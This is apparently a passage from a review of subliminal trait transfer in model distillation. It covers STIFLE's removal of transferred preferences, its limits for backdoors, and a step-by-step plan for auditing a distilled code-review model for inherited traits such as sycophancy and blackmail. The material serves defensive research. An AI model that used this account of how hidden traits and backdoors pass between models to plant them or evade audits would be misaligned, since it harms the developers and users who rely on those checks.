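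The researchers tried the method on ten tasks and nine animals, with Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student and rank-8 LoRA throughout. For each task, they calculated the direction from the other nine students, then removed a fraction α of the tenth student's change along that direction. In every case, some α up to 1 removed the preference without harming task performance. But for the six tasks that involved continuing lists, "task performance" meant only sticking to the format, and the coding task had no performance measure, though a security developer would want one.

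To find out what the direction means, the user raises α well past 1. At values of about 5 to 8, the student mentioned the animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as simple sums or the capital of France. At higher values it produced nonsense. An α above 1 reverses the sign of the trait component. The paper's theory covers the component's size but doesn't explain why the student still mentions the animal instead of avoiding it.

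STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find. In these experiments, the animal prompt was the only difference between teacher and student, so anything the datasets shared was probably the animal preference. A teacher from another family would also leave its phrasing and layout in every dataset, and STIFLE might well return a direction for those instead. Egan and colleagues recommend inspecting the direction before removing anything.

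They also argue that a trait is less dangerous if its transfer varies between datasets, because the student will not show it reliably. That is reasonable for a preference but less reassuring for a backdoor, which does its harm on the rare occasions when its trigger appears. They leave traits like backdoors to future work.

### Building a code reviewer from a frontier teacher

Suppose a company wants a small model to review Python code for security flaws, and plans to train it on reports from a frontier model that it can access only through a paid API. The steps below are based on the evidence so far, which supports some much better than others.

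1. Choose a base model from a different family than the teacher, with open weights, and test it for unwanted traits before training. Experiments support the change of family as protection against signals like those in number lists. It is only partial protection, since Draganov and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025) describes how a Gemma model passed positive feelings about subjects such as Catholicism and New York City to other models through ordinary-looking answers. Testing the base model has a precedent in Conmy's choice of student for the censorship experiment in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*. If the company also needs the student to lack some ability, only fresh or heavily damaged starting weights have experimental support.

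2. Pick out the sensitive prompts and have a second teacher answer them. For a code reviewer, these might include requests to write an attack and questions about whether to tell a customer about a flaw. Experiments by Google DeepMind and Conmy support replacing answers over deleting them, but the choice of prompts here is a guess. The company should test the second teacher before using it and keep a record of which model wrote each answer, as Gisler and colleagues suggest.

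3. Before training, run SALVE several times on the dataset, then on the same prompts answered entirely by the second teacher. Most of both results will probably describe a careful code reviewer, so the differences are what to look at. SALVE has worked on simpler data, but nobody has tried this comparison on domain reports.

4. Train two students from the same base model on the same prompts, one for each teacher, and compare both with the untrained model. Suppose the untrained model agrees with a user's false claim on 6% of 200 test prompts, the main teacher's student on 18% and the second teacher's student on 7%. The gap of 11 points between the students is well beyond the sampling error of about 3, and it points to the main teacher. If both students had reached 18%, the cause could be the prompts, the training itself or a trait that both teachers share. Swapping teachers in this way has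 good experimental support. *Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices* proposes extending it to a grid of students and traits, with an extra student trained on neutral data. Yanagisawa and colleagues' results show why that extra student is useful, because even neutral training shifted the animal probabilities.

5. Consider an early penalty like the one in liminal training. The evidence is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, which would apply if the company later trained a second copy of its reviewer on the first one's reports. With a teacher from another family, the French experiment makes it worth a trial. The company should measure how many flaws the student misses with and without the penalty, because Llama's loss of accuracy shows that the price can be substantial.

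6. Test both students on matters far from code, such as repeated rejection, politically sensitive facts, false claims by the user and the blackmail scenario. Run the tests under the training prompt as well as the one customers will use, and include some questions in the format of the training data, since experiments have shown that a trait can disappear when either changes. Test at several points during training too, because Yanagisawa and colleagues saw some preferences rise sharply and then fall back. For traits that require planning, such as blackmail, test a copy that has first been through the tool-use training suggested earlier for weak students. That last precaution is a guess.

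7. If a trait appears in only one student, replace that teacher's answers to the most closely related prompts, retrain and repeat the tests. This has support for date confusion, blackmail and the denial of facts. If the cause remains unclear, the company could have the teacher write datasets on several other subjects and try STIFLE, although nobody has yet shown that it works when the teacher and student come from different families.
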